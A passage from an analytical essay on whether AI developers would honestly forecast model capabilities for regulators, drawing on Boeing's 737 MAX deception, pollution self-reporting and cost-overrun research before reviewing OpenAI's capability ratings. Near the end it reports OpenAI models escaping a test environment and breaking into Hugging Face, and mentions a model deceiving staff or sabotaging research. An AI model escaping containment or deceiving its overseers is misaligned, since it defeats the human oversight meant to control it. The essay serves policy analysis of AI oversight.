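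Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The deception kept pilots from learning about the system, but the committee also blamed weak FAA oversight and Boeing's engineering assumptions, including those about how pilots would respond. No court has found that the deception alone caused the crashes.

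Senior executives' involvement in the fraud is also unproven. Prosecutors charged only one person, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS. Boeing has accepted responsibility for the fraud, but no individual has been convicted of it. Separately, a Senate Commerce Committee report, from an investigation that began with whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted when MCAS failed. These tests took place before the aircraft returned to service.

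The criminal case has ended without a conviction. The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 but agreed to defer prosecution. In May 2024 it decided that Boeing had broken that agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms in December 2024. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea (Insurance Journal, 2026). Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, although he wrote that the new agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025). On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to revive the case for the victims' families (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026), and in May it declined to rehear their appeals (Curley, 2026). The department can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement, which lasts two years.

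Civil claims have continued. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee who died in the 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash in Ethiopia (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). His widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in open court (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Civil responsibility for a crash is different from guilt of fraud.

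The criminal penalty was $487.2 million, the legal maximum of twice the gain from the crime, which puts Boeing's gain at $243.6 million. By the formula used earlier, a penalty of that size deters a firm only if it expects to pay more than half the time. The crashes cost Boeing many billions more, but mostly because the aircraft was dangerous. If the undisclosed change had been harmless, Boeing would probably have kept its savings.

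Boeing avoided an expensive duty by making a change look small. An AI developer could do the same by describing a model as an update to one it had already tested, even if new post-training had made the model much better at hacking.

Boeing's manufacturing records have also been unreliable. In April 2024 it told prosecutors that workers at its 787 factory in South Carolina had marked steps as complete when they weren't. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes this to poor training, since the workers didn't understand what the marks were for. But Boeing relied on those marks to certify aircraft as safe to fly. Fortune reports that prosecutors nevertheless let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of appointing an independent monitor. The consultant will report to the Justice Department, but being chosen by Boeing gives it some of the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's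 auditors had.

### Where self-reporting has worked

Self-reporting works much better in some other programmes. Under the US Clean Water Act, factories and sewage works measure their own discharges, usually report them monthly, and regularly report exceeding their limits. Knowingly filing a false report can be punished with two years in prison, while honestly reporting a small excess often leads to a modest fine or none.

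Much of the research concerns pulp and paper mills. In the 1990s Benoit Laplante and Paul Rilstone found that inspections, or the threat of them, cut reported pollution from mills in Quebec by about 28% and made the mills file reports more regularly. The more regular reporting suggests that the mills hadn't simply started lying, because a mill with something to hide would be unlikely to report more often. Economists who compared American mills' reports from months with and without government sampling have found little sign of systematic understatement. This suggests that mills weren't routinely inventing figures, though the comparison would miss a mill that ran more cleanly whenever an inspector arrived, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory.

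EPA also encourages companies to look for their own violations: it can waive most or all of the punitive part of the fine if a company finds a violation, reports it promptly and fixes it. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that facilities that reported violations this way later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Companies chose whether to take part, so those that did may already have been trying harder. In related work, they found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. Voluntary disclosure therefore seems to work better alongside inspections than as a replacement for them.

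Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and hazards confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the FAA because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its staff remove names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People have filed more than two million reports, many about errors that nobody else would have noticed.

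These reports can reveal a hazard, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. They also can't make a regulator act. After the first MAX crash, American pilots used the system to complain about the aircraft, including how little information its manual contained about MCAS. The FAA did not ground the MAX until after the second crash.

### Who pays, who measures and what honesty costs

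Much of the difference between these programmes seems to depend on whether the firm pays whoever checks its reports, whether someone else measures the same thing, and how much the firm loses by reporting honestly.

| Programme | Who checks the report | Second measurement | Cost of an honest bad report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual audits | An auditor the plant hires | Almost none | Closure, for the dirtiest plants | Widespread false reports |
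| Gujarat, reformed audits | An auditor paid from a central fund | 20% of readings | The same | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance |
| Chinese plants, strictest regions | Local officials | Satellites, which researchers used later | Expensive equipment or penalties | A reported fall that satellites did not find |
| American injury logs | Government auditors, rarely | Insurance claims, rarely compared | Higher insurance costs, lost contracts | Many missing injuries |
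| 737 MAX training | FAA staff who relied on Boeing | Little outside Boeing | At least $1 million per Southwest aircraft | Deception |
| American water discharges | Government inspectors | Inspectors' samples | Often a small fine | Mostly accurate reports |
| Confidential aviation reports | NASA staff | Sometimes other people's reports | Usually nothing | Frank reports of mistakes |

Comparisons between industries are weak evidence, because paper mills and aircraft makers differ in many other ways. Comparisons within Gujarat and within China are more informative. In Gujarat, the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked but left the pollution penalties alone, and the reports became much more accurate. In China, plants in every region used the same kind of monitor, but compliance cost more in the strictest regions, and the reports departed sharply from satellite readings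 only in those regions. Reporting therefore probably becomes more accurate when either checks improve or honest reporting costs less, even if the other stays the same.

A regulator could apply the first condition to AI forecasts fairly easily. It could choose a forecasting firm at random and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that the firm would have no client to please. It could also give the firm access to each developer's small training runs.

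The second condition is harder to meet because testers can't check a forecast against a model's measured capabilities until the model exists. A second forecast could be made sooner, but it may share the first one's mistakes. The regulator could still hold back part of the forecasting firm's fee and pay it according to accuracy once testers had measured the finished model, much as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors. An independent firm would also build a record faster than any developer. If it made forecasts for six developers, each with two major runs a year, it would make the 25 forecasts needed to detect a two-point bias in just over two years. In practice it would need somewhat longer, because a sudden change in the pace of AI progress would make all its forecasts wrong in the same direction.

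Regulators have the least control over the third condition. The FAA can forgive a pilot's mistake because it wants the information more than it wants to punish the pilot. But when a high forecast requires a developer to delay training and improve its security, the delay is most of what the developer loses by forecasting honestly, and a regulator can't waive it without giving up the protection the forecast was meant to trigger. The regulator can remove some of the other disadvantages, for example by keeping forecasts out of liability lawsuits or promising not to raise a developer's future obligations because of a high forecast. In the earlier ratchet-effect example, the promise about future obligations would cut the developer's gain from understating from $60 million to $40 million.

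## What cost estimates show about bias and honest error

Forecasters can err in the same direction year after year without deliberately slanting their forecasts. Cost estimates help show when consistent error is evidence of slanting, because some estimators gain from a low figure and others from a high one. People who want to build a railway are more likely to win approval if they estimate a low cost, while a firm facing a new pollution rule is more likely to weaken or delay it if it estimates a high cost.

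Researchers comparing estimates with final costs have found that large projects usually cost more than their promoters predicted, while government rules have often cost less than officials predicted. Deliberately skewed estimates could explain both results, but so could honest mistakes. Also, most of the rule estimates that researchers have checked came from regulators rather than firms.

### Overruns on railways, bridges and roads

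Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. The projects were in 20 countries, and builders completed them between 1927 and 1998. For each one, the researchers took the budget at the time of the decision to build, adjusted for inflation and calculated

overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost.

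Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. On average, costs were 28% higher than estimated.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 points |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 points |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 points |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 points |

Overruns did not shrink over the 70 years, whether the researchers sorted projects by the year of the decision or the year of completion. The sample included every project with reliable data, so it was not random. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this probably makes the average too low, because managers with embarrassing overruns have a reason to withhold their figures.

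### The case for deception

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that promoters lied, arguing that honest errors should fall above and below the true cost about equally often. Nobody can predict which geological problem a particular tunnel will meet, but past tunnels show that some problem is likely, so an honest estimator would allow for one.

They also reject optimism as the main cause. A planner may be too hopeful on a first project, but a whole profession is unlikely to stay that way for 70 years while finished projects keep costing more than estimated. They think incentives explain the pattern better, because a low estimate helps a project get started and the penalties for a wrong one have generally been insignificant.

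The most direct evidence comes from interviews by the planning researcher Martin Wachs. Planners, engineers and economists who had worked on American transit projects told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its expected passenger numbers to please an elected official. Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say their own figures support his explanation but are not final proof of it.

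The difference between rail and road estimates also fits with bias. American cities competed for limited federal transit grants, so a low estimate could win money that would otherwise go to another city. States received most of their highway money under a formula, so they had less to gain from a low estimate. But railways are also more complex than roads, which could explain part of the difference.

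Promoters sometimes give low estimates to investors too. When the owner of the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it told investors in the prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the published figure as a best case that investors could easily have taken for an average.

### Changes of scope and the choice of baseline

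Peter Love, a professor at Curtin University in Australia, is more cautious about blaming people's behaviour. According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), Love and co-authors divide the field into "evolution theorists", who attribute overruns to changes in a project as it develops, and "psycho strategists", led by Flyvbjerg, who attribute them to psychology and business strategy. Love pays more attention to what a project includes and to how early decisions affect the way an organisation handles information and risk.

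The builders of the Los Angeles Blue Line added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences at substantial cost, so the finished railway was better than the one in the original budget. The managers of two large Scandinavian crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, objected to Flyvbjerg's figures for a similar reason. Politicians had approved design changes, partly to protect the environment, and the managers wanted to measure overruns from a later budget that included those changes.

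The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on which budget is used as the baseline. If a project starts with a budget of $100 million, politicians add $20 million of improvements and the final cost is $126 million, the overrun is 26% against the original budget and 5% against the revised budget of $120 million.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reply in *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) that the international standard is to start from the estimate at the time of the decision to build, which was the only estimate legislators had when they decided. Promoters may also leave out safety or environmental work that they know a project will need, then add it piece by piece during construction, a practice known as "salami tactics". The dispute became heated, and a 2019 article by Flyvbjerg and twelve co-authors, listed in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), has "De-bunking 'Fake News'" in its title.

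Flyvbjerg's baseline is the right one for measuring how badly an estimate misinformed the people who relied on it, but it can't be used to tell whether the estimator knew the estimate was wrong. For example, if legislators add a station after approving a railway, they cause an overrun that an honest estimator might not have foreseen.

### Picking the lowest estimate

Selection can also produce overruns even when every estimate is honest. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes a version of the "winner's curse" that Quirk and Terasawa analysed in 1986. A planner who chooses the option with the lowest estimated cost for each part of a project will tend to choose options whose costs have been underestimated.

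Suppose a city compares three designs for a bridge. Each would cost $100 million, and the engineers' honest estimates have a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest of the three estimates will average about $83 million, so a city that always picks it will pay about 20% more than that average. The chosen design will run over budget about 88% of the time, close to the 86% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. But their point about learning still applies, because experienced planners could notice the pattern and add a margin.

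Some studies find much smaller overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that Nijkamp and Ubbels found Dutch underestimates of between 0% and 20% and did not think strategic behaviour was a major cause, and that Odeck found an average overrun of 7.9%. Harrington and colleagues report that Robert Haveman found American federal water projects tended to cost less than forecast. An incentive to estimate low doesn't produce large overruns everywhere.

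An honest error can also become a dishonest one. In the 1880s, French engineers underestimated the cost of a canal across Panama because their experience at Suez had misled them. When the company's leaders learned how hard the work would be, they refused to revise the figures for fear that the share price would collapse. An AI developer could likewise file an honest forecast, learn during training that it was too low, and leave it unchanged.

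### What regulations turned out to cost

American agencies must estimate the cost of a major rule before they issue it. Harrington and colleagues found 25 rules with both an agency's estimate and a detailed later study. Most came from the EPA or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Four came from California and three from other countries. The researchers generally called an estimate accurate if the actual figure was within 25% of it.

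| What the agency estimated | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but that is the number for unit costs.

Estimates of total cost were thus far more often too high than too low. For their own rules, however, EPA and OSHA overestimated unit costs for six and underestimated them for six. The state and foreign agencies overestimated unit costs for six of their seven rules. Agencies overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits.

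A low total cost doesn't always mean compliance was cheap. Industry spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. The cost per unit of reduction was higher than OSHA had predicted.

In other cases, people found cheaper methods. The direct costs of a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, were 20–25% of the prediction, partly because a new production process reached the market within a year. Officials once estimated that a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and only three cows had to be destroyed.

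Harrington and colleagues give several other reasons for high estimates:

- Agencies sometimes estimate the maximum cost, partly to protect a rule from challenges in court.
- Officials often soften a rule late in the process without revising the estimate.
- Firms complain when an estimate is too low, but nobody has the same reason to complain when it is too high.
- Agencies get much of their data from the firms they regulate.

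The last two could introduce a firm's bias into an official's honest estimate. But there is little sign that the agencies themselves understated costs to get their rules approved, since their total-cost estimates were more often too high than too low.

### When firms make the estimates

Industry cost estimates are closer to an AI developer's forecast, because the forecasters bear the cost of the rule. Early industry estimates for the 1990 limits on sulphur dioxide went as high as $1,500 a ton. By 1997, a permit to emit a ton cost $75, and by early 1999 about $150.

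Power companies had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but several developments also made compliance cheaper. Equipment that analysts expected to remove 80–85% of the sulphur typically removed about 95%. Older boilers could burn much more low-sulphur coal than engineers had thought, and competition among railways helped lower its price. The gap between $1,500 and $150 therefore can't measure how much the industry deliberately inflated its estimates.

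A 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared EPA's and industry's forecasts with what whole sectors later spent on pollution equipment. EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Deliberate bias may explain why the two sets of forecasts differed, but it is a less likely explanation for the error they shared. Harrington and colleagues warn that the study's data were too broad to support firm conclusions.

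Evan Kwerel showed in 1977 that firms can gain from either a high or a low cost estimate, depending on how the regulator uses it. If the regulator issues tradable permits, firms gain by overstating the cost of cutting pollution, because the regulator will then issue more permits. If it charges a fee for each ton, they gain by understating the cost. The regulator will then expect a modest fee to produce large cuts, and firms will pay less for whatever they still emit. Kwerel also designed a combination of permits and fees that gives firms a reason to report honestly.

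### Mixed results in later reviews

Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) reviews a later set of studies and finds a "slight tendency" to overestimate costs. Agencies overestimated costs for six of eight federal rules and underestimated them for two. But five of the six overestimates concern efficiency standards for household appliances and come from a single study, so they are not really five independent cases.

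One of the two underestimates was for a renewable fuel requirement. EPA had expected advanced biofuels to develop faster than they did, and in 2013 the price of fuel credits implied costs as much as 1,400% above its estimate. Speculation probably raised those prices, but even average prices implied costs well above the estimate. A regulator can make a large error in either direction by misjudging how fast a technology will improve.

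Whether an estimate is judged too high or too low can also depend on what it is compared with. Harrington and colleagues judged that EPA had overestimated the costs of the second phase of the sulphur dioxide programme. Morgenstern counts the costs of the same phase as underestimated, relying on a study that compared actual costs with those of the cheapest possible way of meeting the limits. Almost a quarter of the generating units in that study were not using the cheapest method.

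The EPA published four case studies of its own rules and said they were too few to support broad conclusions about its cost estimates (EPA 2014). Its analysts struggled to separate spending on pollution control from other investments that firms made at the same time.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. They could judge the total cost for only three rules, and EPA had probably overestimated it for two and been roughly right about the third. EPA's estimates of unit costs were probably too high for at least some firms under four rules and too low under two. Fraas and colleagues, two of whom worked at EPA, found that the errors did not generally run in one direction. They also concluded that these studies can't be used to test whether officials shaded their estimates.

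For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied in ways that EPA had not expected. For a rule on fumes from car painting, EPA expected most plants to install expensive treatment equipment. Many carmakers changed their paint instead, and several had been working on cleaner paints with their suppliers before the rule took effect. Those companies knew more than EPA about what compliance would cost, much as an AI developer knows more than outsiders about its small training runs.

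*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that agencies could overestimate the costs of most rules without being biased, because compliance costs probably have a skewed distribution. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. The average is $100 million, so an honest agency that reports the average will overestimate the cost four times out of five. The ratio of its estimate to the actual cost will average 1.67. But its average signed error, the outcome minus the forecast, will be zero, because the underestimates are four times as large as the overestimates and a quarter as frequent.

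Harrington and colleagues were puzzled that new technology seemed to make regulations cheaper than expected but did not seem to do the same for public works. The reason may be strategic, since an agency and its contractors both want a project to grow and the public to ignore its rising cost, whereas regulated firms protest if an official estimate is too low. Another possible reason is that a promoter has to build a particular project, such as a tunnel, while many regulations let firms look for the cheapest way to comply. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that the EPA stressed the value of this flexibility when it reappraised its rule on mercury pollution.

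### What a run of low capability forecasts would mean

A developer's capability forecasts could repeatedly turn out too low because it understated them to avoid obligations, or because progress was unexpectedly fast. That pattern would therefore be as ambiguous as repeatedly high cost estimates from regulated firms. Forecasts that were consistently too low even when progress was unexpectedly slow would be better evidence of deliberate understatement, because a slowdown should make honest forecasts too high.

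Counting how many forecasts were too low doesn't reliably separate bias from honest error, because a single surprise can affect every developer. Suppose six developers each make two forecasts in a year and all twelve prove too low. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. But suppose a general improvement in training methods added five points to every model's score, and honest forecast errors otherwise had a standard deviation of five points. Each forecast would then have an 84% chance of being too low, and the chance that all twelve were too low would be about one in eight. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that such a surprise is plausible.

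Honest forecasters should adjust after progress accelerates unexpectedly, so errors that continued for several years would be more suspicious. Even those errors could be honest if progress had accelerated again. A regulator would learn more by checking whether developers' forecasts were lower when a duty depended on them than when it did not, as researchers did with German bank loans, or by comparing them with forecasts of the same models by people with no stake in the result.

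Selection should make honest capability forecasts too high, because a developer that tests several training methods on small models will usually choose the one with the best predicted result, and part of that result will be luck. Selection therefore can't explain forecasts that come out too low.

Changes of scope will be harder to deal with, because developers often change their plans during training. Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 149, then doubles the planned reinforcement learning, and the model scores 156. If the original forecasting method gives 154 for the training the developer did, then five of the seven extra points came from the change of plan and two from error in the method. A regulator could calculate this only if the developer had filed its method and planned training with the forecast. The regulator would also need to find out when the developer decided to add the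 training, since a company could file a plan that omits training it already intends to do, much as promoters do with salami tactics.

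## What AI developers have forecast and disclosed so far

AI developers have publicly predicted a great deal about their models, but hardly any of those predictions determined whether a legal duty applied. When a legal duty or published commitment did depend on a model's capabilities, the company was usually rating a model it had already trained. Like forecasts, these ratings leave room for judgement.

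### When low forecasts are evidence of shading

Suppose a developer has forecast the scores of six models and all six did better than forecast. This gives a regulator weaker evidence that the developer deliberately understated its forecasts if forecasters with no stake in the number also tend to predict too low. With independent errors that are equally likely in either direction, an honest developer would have a 1 in 64 chance of being too low all six times. If forecasters with no stake predict too low 80% of the time, an honest developer with the same habits would have a 0.8⁶, or about 26%, chance of doing so.

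Six low forecasts would still be slightly suspicious. If a developer that deliberately understates its forecasts is too low 90% of the time, it has a 53% chance of making six low forecasts, about twice the honest developer's chance. A regulator who had thought deliberate understatement as likely as not would now put the odds at about two to one in favor of it.

The size of the errors is more informative. If a panel of disinterested forecasters is six points too low for a model and the developer is eight points too low, the shared six points probably reflect a surprise, which leaves two to explain. Subtracting the panel's error also makes small biases easier to detect. When honest errors had a standard deviation of five points, a regulator needed about 25 forecasts to tell a two-point bias from chance. If most of that error comes from shared surprises and the developer's own part has a standard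 deviation of three points, about nine forecasts are enough, provided the panel's average has little error of its own.

If the panel hasn't seen the developer's small training runs, an honest developer should forecast more accurately than the panel. A developer that is only as accurate as the panel may be withholding what it knows.

### Forecasters with no stake

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

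The table gives some of the forecasts for the end of 2026. Todd's were higher than most people's, so most people missed by more.

| What people forecast | Whose forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
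| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd thinks his own forecast of the industry's revenue may prove too high.

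One reason is that progress had recently sped up and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Extending the older trend would have predicted only about 53% of the gains that followed. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

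Company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of people with no stake, so some of their optimism probably came from knowledge. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. That error is small in months, but the wait could be three times as long as they predicted.

These results count against the idea that developers play down their future models in public. They fit the case for overstatement and the audience view equally well, because investors and recruits could hear nearly all of these statements. Only a forecast that investors couldn't hear would distinguish the two. Todd's scoring is also informal. He chose which predictions to include, and most of them concern the best model in the world by a certain date, whereas a capability forecast concerns one developer's next model.

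Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, including in its recommendations to the White House's science office. Its description of powerful AI sets a high bar but leaves so much open that Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, had to infer which kinds of work such a system could automate. A company determined to look harmless to officials would be unlikely to volunteer this prediction, but the prediction triggered no obligations and the recommendations were public, so we can't infer from it what Anthropic would tell a regulator in confidence.

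### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Cotra and Denain date the sudden acceleration in the decline of OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026. A forecast that extended the older trend from then until November would have put the decline at less than 0.02. On METR's fitted line, loss fell by about 0.12. The error of about 0.10 is larger than the total improvement of about 0.07 over the previous three years.

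OpenAI's own forecasters may have expected the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research improvements arrived together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model known as Spud in much the same way when it appeared around March 2026. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is certain.

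If gw is right, people inside OpenAI knew that a large improvement was coming, so a low forecast from them in January would have been suspicious. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a forecast, and no rule required one. The episode therefore isn't evidence for any of the three views over the others, though it does show how far a developer's information can differ from that of the panel judging it.

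### Which models count as frontier models

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, with a system card, which is a report on a model's abilities and risks. The card at first stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but OpenAI soon removed the sentence. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

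OpenAI gained nothing from the classification in the first case, since it published the safety report anyway. In the second, the classification allowed it to release GPT-4.1 without a report. No law required one, but OpenAI had voluntarily committed to publishing safety information about its important models. It also had a reasonable basis for the classification, since its reasoning models were stronger than GPT-4.1 at many difficult tasks. Two days later it released o3 with a full report. An honest company or one avoiding paperwork could have made the same decision, so the case doesn't show which explanation is right.

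The two cases show how much a word's definition can matter when a company applies it to its own product. "Frontier" could refer to a model's size, its general ability or its most dangerous skill. GPT-4.5 was at OpenAI's frontier in size but behind it in its most dangerous skill.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's own policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical, and the company promises certain safeguards at each. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

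In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company acknowledges that it lacked definitive evidence for the rating but could not rule High out. It used three tests:

- On professional hacking puzzles, the model did no better than its predecessor.
- On attacks against web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87%.
- In simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53%.

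The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by an outside security firm, Irregular. A company looking for a reason to rate the model below High could have pointed to that result. OpenAI still rated it High, which brought obligations to monitor users and restrict their access to hacking skills.

A dispute arose over a different safeguard, protection against the model itself in case it deceived staff or sabotaged research while OpenAI used it internally. The Preparedness Framework appeared to require this protection. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the protection only when a High rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for that ability, so it relied on substitutes and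 expert judgement, and concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it.

OpenAI gave the model the higher rating for hacking because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached High, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguard. The system card does contain some evidence of long-range autonomy. US government testers saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI also admitted that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's work only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal risks. If OpenAI had found long-range autonomy, it would have had to apply a safeguard that it hadn't finished building.

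The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model in question lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already achieved the world's top results on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

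Of the cases made public so far, this one best supports the view that developers understate capabilities. OpenAI made the lower judgement on the question where a higher one would have burdened it most. The case isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may really have meant the narrower wording. The company also published its interpretation and its doubts about its own tests, without which outsiders could not have objected.

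### From High to Critical

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High capability. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument that followed over whether the models were Critical.

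Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which could be one of the most burdensome obligations for a leading developer.

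Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, both thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition, though Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The first route to a Critical rating requires flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws in this attack included the most serious kind. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models were Critical, a spokesperson didn't answer but promised a technical report after a full review. OpenAI could have responded this way to avoid a halt or because it was waiting for its investigators.

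In September OpenAI rated its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity. A company with a fixed tendency to rate its models low wouldn't have done that. But few people would have believed a lower rating after a public attack, so the change fits the view that firms respond to what their audience can check. The rating also doesn't seem to have kept Astra off the market. The promised halt lasts only until the safeguards are specified, so a company that already has them ready loses little by giving the higher rating.

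### Risk tiers that OpenAI didn't publish

In May 2026, OpenAI adopted a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its safety framework under both SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it would place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, with different safeguards for each tier.

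It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. When it published the newer policy, OpenAI had similarly described it as an application of the framework to particular laws.

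OpenAI is unlikely to have omitted the cybersecurity tiers to make Astra look harmless, since it had publicly given Astra its highest rating for that danger under its older policy, the Preparedness Framework. But that framework doesn't assess loss of control, so OpenAI published no rating of that risk under either policy, two months after its own models had escaped from a test. OpenAI may have left the rating out to understate the risk, or it may simply have failed to complete the paperwork. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation gives a company of its size little financial reason to avoid either.

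Signatories to the EU Code file timelines for reaching the next risk tier. These are the closest thing to a capability forecast in current practice, and nobody seems to have publicly compared one with what later happened. The AI Office could start with any cyberattack timelines that companies filed in May 2026, just before a period of unusually fast progress. The comparison would be useful only if the office also asked people outside the companies for dates, because even honest timelines written that spring were probably too late.

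*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. In both disputes over OpenAI's compliance, the first public challenge came from a small non-profit that had compared one published document with another. Such a comparison can show that a tier is missing, but not that a stated tier is too low.

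A high rating may also be risky in court. California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. OpenAI's ratings could help the state prove what OpenAI knew. Other developers' lawyers may decide that writing down less is safer, which would support the case for understatement in future. But the state's main complaint is about missing safeguards, and a company that had rated its models harmless before such an attack could be accused of carelessness.

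### Anthropic's own thresholds

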